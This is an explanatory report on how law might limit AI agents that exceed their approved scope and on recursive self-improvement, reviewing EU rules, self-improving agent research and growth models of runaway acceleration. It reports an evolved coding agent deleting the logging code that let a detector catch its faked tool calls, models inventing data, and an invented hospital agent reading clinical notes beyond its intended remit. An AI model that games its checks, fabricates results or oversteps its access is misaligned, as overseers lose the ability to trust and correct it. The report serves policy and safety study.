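# Legal limits on AI agents that outgrow their original scope, and on runaway self-improvement

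## Three ways an AI agent can leave its original scope

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal through a series of actions, with little human involvement between steps. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, process invoices and keep calendars. An agent's original scope is the set of purposes, permissions and capabilities for which somebody approved, sold or instructed it. Lawmakers are asking how the law should respond when an agent "evolves beyond" that scope. The phrase covers three different events, and a legal rule that deals well with one will usually miss the others. An agent can act outside its permissions without changing. It can change after approval, through learning, updates or new tools. It can also help build a more capable successor.

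### Models, agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is built around a model, today usually a large language model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training it on data. On its own, a model takes an input, returns an output and stops. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) explain that a model becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, letting it observe its surroundings, choose an action, see the result and continue until it meets a stopping condition. This software, called the scaffold or harness, holds the standing instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules. Anyone with access to the scaffold, including the agent itself, can read and rewrite it without retraining the model.

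The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) call this a deliberate choice, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture and an agent meets every element of its definition of an AI system. They also point out that when a company builds an agent on somebody else's model, the Act regulates both the model and the agent, and the duties for each may fall on different companies.

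In EU law, the provider is the company that develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the company that uses it under its own authority. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "deployer" for a company in the middle of the supply chain that adapts a model for a particular use, and calls the EU's deployer the "user". A draft that uses the term "deployer" therefore needs to define it.

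Two more terms come up mainly in discussions of successors. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Legal definitions require something measurable, so statutes use the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, or both. For example, the EU's stricter duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and to those the European Commission designates. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release.

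### The hospital agent, an invented example

Suppose a software vendor sells a hospital an agent that books appointments. The agent is allowed to read and edit the calendar, read patients' messages requesting appointments, look up their phone numbers and send texts.

In March, two patients want the same appointment slot. The agent's goal is to fill the calendar without conflicts, so it opens both patients' clinical notes to find out which of them can wait. It can open them because the hospital's IT department issued it a login with wider access than the people who wrote its instructions had assumed.

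In June the vendor retrains the model on the agent's own booking logs. The logs contain many corrections by receptionists, who kept moving sicker patients forward, and from these the agent learns to rank patients by urgency. It uses only the booking messages, which the hospital had always let it read.

By autumn, nothing has changed at the hospital, but the vendor is running a copy of the agent in its own offices, where the agent writes the code, training data and tests for the model that will replace it.

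For this last event, the vendor represents a developer of frontier models, because no one expects runaway self-improvement to start at a firm that sells booking software.

### An act, a product and a development process

Opening the clinical notes was an act, so judging it mainly requires comparing what the agent did with what it had permission to do. A rule about modified products would not apply, because the model and scaffold were the same in March as on the day of sale.

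Such acts are awkward for the law because it is unclear who controlled them. Reed and colleagues separate "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent. Regulation generally assumes that whoever answers for an activity also controls how it is done, but the hospital controlled only the goal and not the step that broke the rule. One could argue that the hospital should still answer for the agent because it chose to use it, as it would for a machine or an outside person appointed to act on its behalf. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility in those two cases is not absolute and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions were in place against them. That is less of an obstacle in the March episode, because the risk of giving an agent an overly broad login is easy to foresee. The case would be much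 harder if the agent had found its way around a properly narrow login.

The June ranking looks different because the agent stayed within its permissions at every step, both in the messages it read and in the slots it offered. The product the hospital had bought had changed, so product law is the natural law to apply. The AI Act fits here because it belongs to a framework of more than 70 EU product laws, covering everything from toys to pressure vessels, that require an assessment before sale. But that assessment describes the product only as it was on the day it was assessed. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, traces the regulatory problem in both the United States and Europe to the fact that regulators designed approval for products that don't change, while a self-evolving agent keeps changing after the hospital installs it.

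EU law addresses this mismatch through the concept of a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a change after release that the provider's initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose (the use the provider specifies). Going from booking to ranking by urgency could well qualify by altering the intended purpose. It is less clear whether the agent was high-risk when it only booked appointments. Nannini and colleagues list scheduling in the same healthcare category as diagnosis and mark the whole category high-risk, but in their own analysis the classification depends on the use, and a clinical agent qualifies through the medical-device route only if its intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device.

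Neither approach covers what the vendor did in the autumn. The agent had every permission it needed to work on the vendor's code, and the product at the hospital did not change. The successor is a new model, which the vendor may never sell. A law that covered this would have to regulate the development process: which models a company lets work on the next one, on what terms, and with how much checking by people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls for a law of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposed principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement raises the capacity to make the next one. A speed limit on that process would bind a company before it had any product to assess.

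A duty that begins when a model goes on sale begins too late if its developer has already used it internally for months to help train its replacement. The AI Act also exempts some research from its scope, according to the unofficial copy in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, and a developer that kept its best model in-house would presumably try to claim these exemptions.

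### Cases on the border

Some agents drift without anyone retraining them. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that build up memory across sessions until their behaviour shifts, or that combine their existing tools in ways nobody documented. A provider can roughly test whether such an agent has committed a forbidden act or become a changed product by running the version it originally assessed, with its memory empty, many times on the same task. If that version also opens the clinical notes, the problem is the permissions, but if only the agent with six months of memory does so, the product has changed. This test requires a saved copy of the old version. Nannini and colleagues likewise say that without dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, the provider cannot tell real drift from the random variation that all such systems show.

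Distinguishing a changed product from recursive self-improvement requires a different test, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) provides a good one: improvement is recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement is made. If the vendor retrains the hospital agent every month by the same method, this is ordinary learning, however good the agent gets. If the agent rewrites the method and the vendor uses the new version the following month, the improvement is recursive. Chen and colleagues draw a related distinction based on the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that one version is better than another. Improvement against a fixed, external evaluator is bounded, but a system that can also change its evaluator has no fixed standard to limit its improvement.

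Both tests cover only systems that change themselves, which leaves a large gap. The vendor's agent can write a successor without changing its own weights or scaffold, so a ban on "AI that modifies itself" would not stop the vendor. Chen and colleagues put automated AI research in its own category because improvement there compounds across systems rather than within one.

Loop closure is the degree to which the steps of improving an AI system run without human work or decisions. At the open end of the scale that Chen and colleagues use, a person reviews every change. Further along, an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to release. At the closed end, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Lawmakers have to decide where on this scale a law should apply, and people who agree about the danger can disagree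 about where that is. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee writing for himself, supports laws that would keep humans in practical control of how companies develop AI. He objects to treating every use of AI to improve AI as the danger, because developers have worked that way for a long time. If he is right, a rule that applied at the open end would forbid a great deal of routine engineering.

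### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Several hacking incidents involving autonomous agents had already drawn public attention during the year to the first problem, action outside permission, and members of Congress had proposed bills on self-improvement. The strongest evidence about successors came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had given METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. According to the extracts in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The models responsible were unreleased, and human researchers still controlled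 the work.

These figures deserve some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. Ball reports that sceptics credit Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power instead, though METR said it was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's view that no model can yet build its successor without human help, but that models could become able to "in the near future", which could easily be before legislation is passed.

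### The drafter's order of work

Anyone drafting a limit must decide what to regulate, where to draw the line, what evidence would show a breach, and who is held responsible for it. For the hospital agent, those decisions might be as follows.

| | Opening the records | Ranking by urgency | Writing the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An act | A product | A development process |
| Line | The records and tools on the hospital's list | The purpose and behaviour that the provider assessed before sale | No change to the successor's training without human review |
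| Evidence | Access logs, set against the list | Tests of the retrained version against the old one | Records of who or what wrote, checked and approved each change |
| Who answers | The hospital for the login, the vendor for the agent's design | The vendor, as provider | The vendor, as developer |

The order matters because each decision narrows the next. Drafters who first decide who is liable ("AI companies shall be liable if…") tend to discover late that nobody can say what counts as a breach. If they start with where the legal limit lies, they may choose one that can be crossed without leaving evidence.

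*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) shows how the first three decisions can fit together in a product, an agent for credit decisions that improves itself while in use. Its designers let only the scaffold change. They fix in advance the possible edits, the library of parts the agent may use and the rule for admitting a new version, so a provider could include all of this in the documentation that the AI Act requires before release. A gate logs every admission and rejection before the new version goes live, and a cryptographic chain links the entries so that later tampering would show. The designers report that they verified 90 such logs. In exchange for these clear limits, they give up any learning by the model itself. The log also covers only one product, so it would not show whether the lender's engineers were using the same agent to build another.

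Evidence about a development process is much harder to get, because the company whose conduct is in question holds nearly all of it. For example, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR read Anthropic's public August risk report, a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A regulator with only the public report would have started with an understated account of that acceleration.

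Who is responsible depends on what each party could have known and prevented. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models tend to fail but not what customers will do with them, while users know their own plans and may never hear about the failures. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, and have the law take account of what each company further up the chain contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital's own staff had done the June retraining, those duties could have passed from the vendor to the hospital.

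## How AI systems take part in improving AI today

In the hospital example, the vendor's agent wrote the code, training data and tests for its own replacement. Parts of this are already routine engineering. Chen and colleagues collected 1,250 papers on self-improving AI from 2024 to July 2026, 74% of them from 2026, and sorted them by what the system improves. The categories range from a model revising a single answer to a model doing the research that produces new models.

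Nearly all of the papers study bounded self-refinement, where the standard for "better" is fixed and outside the system. Most also fall in the middle of the loop-closure scale, where people audit the outcomes but not each change. Few papers study open-ended recursive self-improvement, where the system also changes the standard. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that they can see only what the leading laboratories choose to publish, which leaves out the most advanced work.

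### Revising an answer

In the simplest loop, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. Its weights and scaffold do not change, so the improvement is lost when the session ends. Coding agents use the same loop with better feedback, because they can run the program, read the error messages and try again.

When AI models revise their own work, the quality of the feedback matters more than the number of rounds. In Chen and colleagues' Mirror Loop experiment, models from three companies criticised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. Informational change per round fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rephrasing themselves. A single check against outside evidence, in the third round, restored progress. Huang and colleagues had earlier found that models can make their answers worse when they correct their own reasoning unaided.

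Even when nobody reads the drafts, people are usually still involved because someone wrote the tests or chose the source that the model checks against. People who worry about runaway AI aren't worried about models revising their drafts this way, but a statute aimed at "systems that improve their own outputs" would cover it.

### Rewriting the scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Changes to an agent's scaffold persist. An agent that writes itself a better search tool still has it the next day, even though the underlying model has not changed.

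Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own code in this way. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to a real system, so the Darwin version makes the change first and then tests it. It starts from one simple agent and repeats a cycle:

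1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the others.

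The choice of parent follows a formula. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1, which is still about twice that of an untried agent that solves only 20% (0.047). The search thus favours strong agents without giving up on weak ones. This turned out to be useful, because the ancestry of the best agent included two that had scored below their own parents.

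After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench, a test made of real problem reports from software projects. The first agent had solved 20.0%. On the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were fairly ordinary. The first agent could only view or overwrite entire files, while its descendants could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. The descendants also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one.

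Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so the coding agents could improve but the editor could not. That version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. On these figures, 19 points of the 30-point gain needed no recursion, and letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. The archive mattered more, since the system reached only 23.0% when it always built on its latest version instead of drawing on the archive.

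The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench sample, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot gained only a little over one percentage point with each of two Claude models. Even so, a regulator who had assessed only the SWE-bench agent's underlying model would have missed a change that more than doubled the agent's score.

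The system could not alter the underlying models, the benchmarks, the way it chose parents or the conditions for joining the archive. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this for later because training a model takes a lot of computation. People chose the objective, wrote the outer loop, confined the agents to an isolated environment and monitored the scores and code changes. The paper does not describe anyone approving each edit before the next round began.

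One of their side experiments shows how a fixed evaluator can still fail. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without having called any tool, and the researchers set the system to fix this. Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code logged whenever it used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it had faked a tool call. After only two modifications in its lineage, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model still fabricated tool calls, but the detector could no longer catch them.

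The researchers hid the checking functions from the agent and report that such cheating was more frequent when they did not. Hiding them was not enough because the agent could still edit the code that supplied the detector with its data. A legal condition that the evaluator stay "outside the system" would also have to cover that data.

### Rewriting the improver: Hyperagents

Other researchers have since varied the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Live-SWE-Agent is harder to regulate because it has no separate improvement phase after which anyone could inspect the result.

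The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at improving itself only because the tests and the self-editing were both coding tasks, a limitation its successors mostly share. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code as a result. People had also written the procedure for choosing what each agent should improve, and the system could not change it.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent receives the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left. Its instructions allow it to change any part of the program, including itself. The archive and the testing work much as before.

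The researchers tried this on coding, on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and on writing the reward function (the scoring rule used in training) for a simulated four-legged robot. In coding, it did about as well as its predecessor. The table gives median scores over five runs on the other two tasks, using test problems the agents had not seen.

| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
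|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Same system, meta agent held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to the task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from zero in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning that format. The advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task. A cautious reading is that the system found for itself an improvement procedure about as good as one that people had designed for the purpose, which would still save a notable amount of human work.

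Zhang and colleagues tested whether skill at improving agents carries over to a new subject. They took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to produce agents that could grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, while the evolved ones achieved 0.630. Transferring the meta agent alone accounted for nearly all of this gain (0.620), while transferring the task agent alone gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had written themselves a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory for notes on what had worked. Neither tool is specific to a subject, which probably explains why they transferred.

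That is evidence of a system improving the way it improves, but much weaker evidence of acceleration. When the researchers ran the whole system for 200 rounds on the grading task, the runs that began with evolved agents ended at 0.640 and the runs that began from scratch ended at 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting with a better improver clearly helped early on, but the experiment did not establish that it led to a higher final score.

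The underlying models, tasks and evaluation stayed fixed in all the experiments, and the method for selecting parents stayed fixed in the main ones. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

Hyperagents also shows that a system can be recursive without being open-ended, as the previous section defines those terms. The system is recursive because the changes it keeps alter how it makes the next ones, but it is bounded because it cannot change the evaluator. A drafter who treats "recursive" and "open-ended" as synonyms would put this laboratory experiment in the same class as the runaway process that the law is meant to prevent.

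### Retraining a model on its own output

A model can also help change its own weights. In the basic method, the model attempts many problems with known answers, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, trains on them and repeats the process. Researchers have removed the human contributions one at a time. In self-rewarding training, the model also grades its solutions, so nobody has to supply the answers. In self-play, it invents the problems too. Chen and colleagues report that self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the result, as in formal mathematics.

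Without such a check, these loops tend to break down. A model that grades its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it, so it can end up rewarding the mistakes it is most confident about. Models trained repeatedly on only their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned. Training can be unstable even with a correct checker. In one study of code training that Chen and colleagues discuss, success rates climbed and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes nearly to zero. In practice, developers mix in outside data, so people still have some influence through the data they choose.

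Models also produce training data for other models. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count creating or curating data for the next generation of models as a form of recursive improvement, and think it plausible that this is already happening. They also write that the automation of AI research by AI "has only just begun".

Some loops of this kind exist to make models safer. In October, *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a loop that repeatedly retrains a model to resist attempts to make it produce harmful material. In each round, automated attackers probe the current model and save the attacks that succeed. An automated research process tests combinations of attack data and training methods on a small scale, then runs full training with the promising ones. A new version replaces the old one only if it is safer, has not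 lost too much ability to follow instructions, and has not begun refusing too many harmless requests. If no version qualifies, the loop stops.

The average success rate of a type of attack not included in the training fell from 86.01% to 31.45% across four models. The acceptance rule compares each candidate with both the first model and the latest one, so small losses cannot accumulate over the rounds. Zheng and colleagues call the process recursive only in a limited sense, since the search procedure and the evaluation never change. A ban on "recursive self-improvement" that didn't define the term could still plausibly prohibit this process, and developers would lose a way of fixing dangerous models.

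### Changing the evaluator

All of these loops depend on the evaluator. Chen and colleagues rank the kinds in use from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests that run the code, models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. The most impressive self-improvement in the literature relies on the first two, though Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law.

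The reliable evaluators cover the fewest tasks, and systems can outgrow any fixed test, so researchers have also worked on improving the evaluators. Some research agents revise the guidelines used to score their own reports. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its agents and their evaluators together, so later agents face a different standard from earlier ones.

This may be a sensible way to keep tests demanding, but it also weakens the human role that survives in the other loops. A person can inspect a fixed evaluator once and know what every later version of the system had to achieve. If the evaluator keeps changing, someone has to keep inspecting it, because rising scores may only mean that the test has become easier. Chen and colleagues regard it as an open question whether joint evolution stops a model from confirming its own errors or only shifts that problem to the evaluator. They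 see the highest safety stakes where a system revises its evaluator with no human review, and found few published examples.

### Handing over the research process

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, does research by searching among programs. A language model proposes a program, an automatic evaluator scores it, and the model builds further proposals on the best programs. According to Chen and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's discoveries have sped up matrix multiplication (the main operation in training a model), improved the scheduling of Google's data centres and simplified circuits in its chips. AI output has therefore already made AI development more efficient. Like the vendor's agent, AlphaEvolve did this without modifying itself.

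A-Evolve-Training may be the published system closest to a closed loop. It ran the whole post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on large amounts of data. Over several weeks and four rounds, the system proposed changes to the data and method, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

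Partway through, A-Evolve-Training detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while the external score was not improving, and it began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Human researchers do the same when they suspect that a metric has become unreliable. The opposite happened with the deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and nobody yet knows which behaviour to expect from a given system. People still set A-Evolve-Training's objective and the range of options it could search.

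Results are worse where no program can check the work. Chen and colleagues describe ResearchArena, a test in which coding agents carried out complete research projects. Automated reviewers that saw only the written papers scored the best agent level with the average human submission to a leading conference. Reviewers who also looked at the code and data found this assessment too favourable. Another test, of scientific integrity, gave seven models tasks where the only honest outcome was to admit failure. When data were missing, all seven made up data, although some disclosed it.

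Choosing what to study is harder still. It requires judging proposals, and twelve leading models were too optimistic about the soundness of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. It also requires noticing when a question is no longer worth asking. Chen and colleagues argue that better evaluators cannot provide this ability, because an evaluator takes the question as given. For now, people contribute most by choosing what to study, and a company could keep them in that role while automating the rest of the research.

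### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's main body of software. This figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build or how carefully anyone reviewed it. It could reach 100% even if a person approved every change.

Anthropic has since published a measure that comes closer to measuring loop closure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people still supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the same family of models did the work and rated who had led it. With a change this large, the direction is probably right, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

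OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

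An independent test from July had less favorable results. In two case studies for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

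The test covered only two cases, and the laboratories have since released stronger models. It also does not contradict the companies' figures, because the working conditions differ. Inside a laboratory, people pick the questions, break them into well-defined tasks and step in when something goes wrong. Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens when agents have to get from an open question to a convincing answer. METR found in October that human researchers still control the work at Anthropic.

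### What a definition has to settle

On this evidence, a law against AI systems improving AI would prohibit coding assistants, safety retraining and much of machine-learning research. If the law covered only improvement "without human involvement", it might prohibit nothing, because a person always chooses the objective or starts the computers.

A definition based on how closed the improvement loop is has to specify which steps count, because a system can automate some steps and leave others to people. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software proposed the changes, tested them and decided which agents to keep, but people set the goal, and the researchers did not deploy the agents in real development work. Lawyers could accurately describe this as either a closed loop or a supervised experiment.

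The definition should therefore name the decisions a person must make. Requiring a person to approve each change before the next round is demanding, and would have stopped both ReSI and A-Evolve-Training from running as they did. Approving only the finished model takes much less work, but by then the system may have gone through many rounds that nobody examined. As a middle option, a law could require human approval for any change to the evaluator or to the improvement procedure itself. Hyperagents would need that approval constantly, while a system that just retrains by a fixed method would rarely need it.

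A rule that requires human approval also needs to define the minimum that counts as approval. If agents write most of a company's code, a person can approve hundreds of changes a day by clicking a button. The record would show a human decision at every step, although in practice AI would be improving AI with almost no human involvement.

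## What would make self-improvement accelerate out of control

Most later discussion of runaway AI starts from an argument the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He argued that if people built a machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual task, it would also surpass people at designing machines. It could then design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

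An explosion requires each gain to make the next one at least as easy to get, a premise his argument leaves unstated. The argument establishes that each machine could design a better one, but not how long each design would take. If every improvement were sufficiently harder to find than the last, the machines would keep improving, but more and more slowly. In Hyperagents, the closest experimental test so far, starting with a better improver helped early on but made no significant difference to the final score.

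### A growth model with two exponents

Economists who study research have a standard way of writing this premise down. Let S be the level of an AI developer's software, so that S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful work. Let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = k · E^λ · S^(−β)

where the growth rate is proportional (so many per cent a year) and k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace, and if it is lower, the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

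While people do the research, E grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting S for E makes the growth rate k · S^(λ−β), so growth speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

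The table takes λ = 1, fixed hardware and a first doubling of 12 months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Third doubling | 9.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Seventh doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| First ten doublings together | 75 months | 120 months | 295 months |

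At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings fit into about 110 months. On paper, the software is then infinitely good. Genewein and colleagues call this growth hyperbolic, and say that in real, finite systems frictions usually bend the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity. They also say that nobody knows where those frictions would set in for AI research.

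The early part of the table is more useful to a lawmaker than the eventual infinity. After three doublings, the runaway case is about four months ahead of steady growth, so anyone watching the trend for those first three years would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

### What a law could change: gain, closure, hardness and delay

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research and that each improvement takes effect at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. He models the whole development system, including its researchers, chips and tests, with four quantities:

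- Recursive gain (a) is how much a more capable model would raise research productivity if nothing held it back.
- Closure (χ, between 0 and 1) is the share of that potential gain that survives evaluation and training and reaches the successor.
- Hardness (σ) is how fast further progress becomes more difficult.
- Delay (τ) is the time between an improvement and its return as faster research.

Gain, closure and hardness combine into a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, much like the one for an epidemic. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if R is below 1, its effect fades. Burtsev says that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition from an economic model.

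With full closure and no delay, R is the same ratio as r in the growth model, since gain corresponds to λ and hardness to β. Suppose r is 1.2 and a law requires human review that lets only 80% of the potential gain through to the next model. R then drops to 0.96, and the process no longer amplifies itself.

Burtsev's closure measures how much of the gain gets through, whereas loop closure falls as people take on more of the work. He notes that his measure can be high even with many people involved, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. A review requirement therefore lowers R only if reviewers hold back some of the gain, which they don't do if they approve everything by rote.

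A waiting period, meaning a fixed time before a company may use a new model to improve later ones, lengthens the delay τ and so limits the speed of self-improvement. However much research effort a company adds, the rate of amplification cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, so doubling the delay halves the maximum rate. A waiting period can't turn a self-amplifying process into a fading one, because R does not depend on the delay.

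| Legal measure | What it changes | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-improvement without human review | Closure, if reviewers hold changes back | Can bring R below 1 |
| Waiting period | Delay | Slower amplification, same R |
| Cap on research computing or spending | Baseline pace of research | Slower progress, same R in the simplest version |
| Limits on sharing methods and models | Transfer between developers | Can bring the R of the whole industry below 1 |

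The last row comes from an extension of the model to several developers. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 alone, and each gains improvements worth 0.4 from the other, their combined R is 1.1. A regulator who tested them separately would find neither above 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers who are each below 1 but share freely get from human-level to superhuman AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for more secretive competitors who put in more effort.

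These durations are not forecasts. Burtsev chose a baseline without feedback in which AI reaches broadly human level after 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys, and a much higher, superhuman level after 96. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, shortens these to about 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback he tried shortens them to 4.5 and just under 5 years. He says that no direct measurements establish the values of gain or hardness, so the model cannot be used to determine which of these cases is closest to reality.

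A steep benchmark curve is not enough to show whether improvement has become self-amplifying, with R above 1. Feedback can bring powerful AI forward by decades without R ever exceeding 1, and a process that has just crossed 1 looks at first like ordinary progress. Even after that point, growth need not continue forever, because R falls again as ideas become harder to find, until some new method makes further progress possible.

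### The brakes

Limited computing power for experiments is probably the most important brake on acceleration. AI researchers can propose thousands of ideas, but they can test only as many as their chips allow. In a simple economic model called Cobb-Douglas, with labour and experiment computing weighted equally, ten times the labour with the same chips yields only about 3.2 times the output (the square root of ten).

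Better software eases this constraint. Genewein and colleagues note that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as more hardware, so researchers can run more experiments on the chips they have. This helps less with experiments that are reliable only at the scale of the largest models, because developers keep making those models larger.

Experiments also take time, and adding researchers can't make a training run instant. But the delay may already be short. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The runs may have overlapped, so we can't tell from those dates how long a full cycle takes, but they make Burtsev's assumed half-year delay seem cautious.

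Evaluation slows self-improvement wherever no program can check the work. It also gets harder as output rises, because human reviewers have a fixed number of hours. A company could remove this limit by letting AI do the reviewing. Of all the ways to remove limits on self-improvement, this one worries people most, because human reviewers are also the ones who would catch a dangerous change.

Chip manufacture is the slowest part of the system. Genewein and colleagues break recent yearly growth in effective computing into better hardware (about 1.5-fold), higher spending on it (2.5-fold) and more efficient algorithms (at least 3-fold). AI that improves its own software directly affects only the algorithms. New chips need factories, data centres and power, which take years to build.

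How much hardware limits self-improvement depends on how much spare computing power exists when AI reaches human level. In an illustration by Burtsev, hardware never gets in the way if there is eight times the necessary computing power, but having only twice the necessary amount slows the later climb to superhuman AI. The growth model runs away at r = 1.2 on a fixed stock of chips, which is the usual reason given for thinking that hardware doesn't have to grow. This holds only if r stays above 1 once researchers have run short of computing power for experiments.

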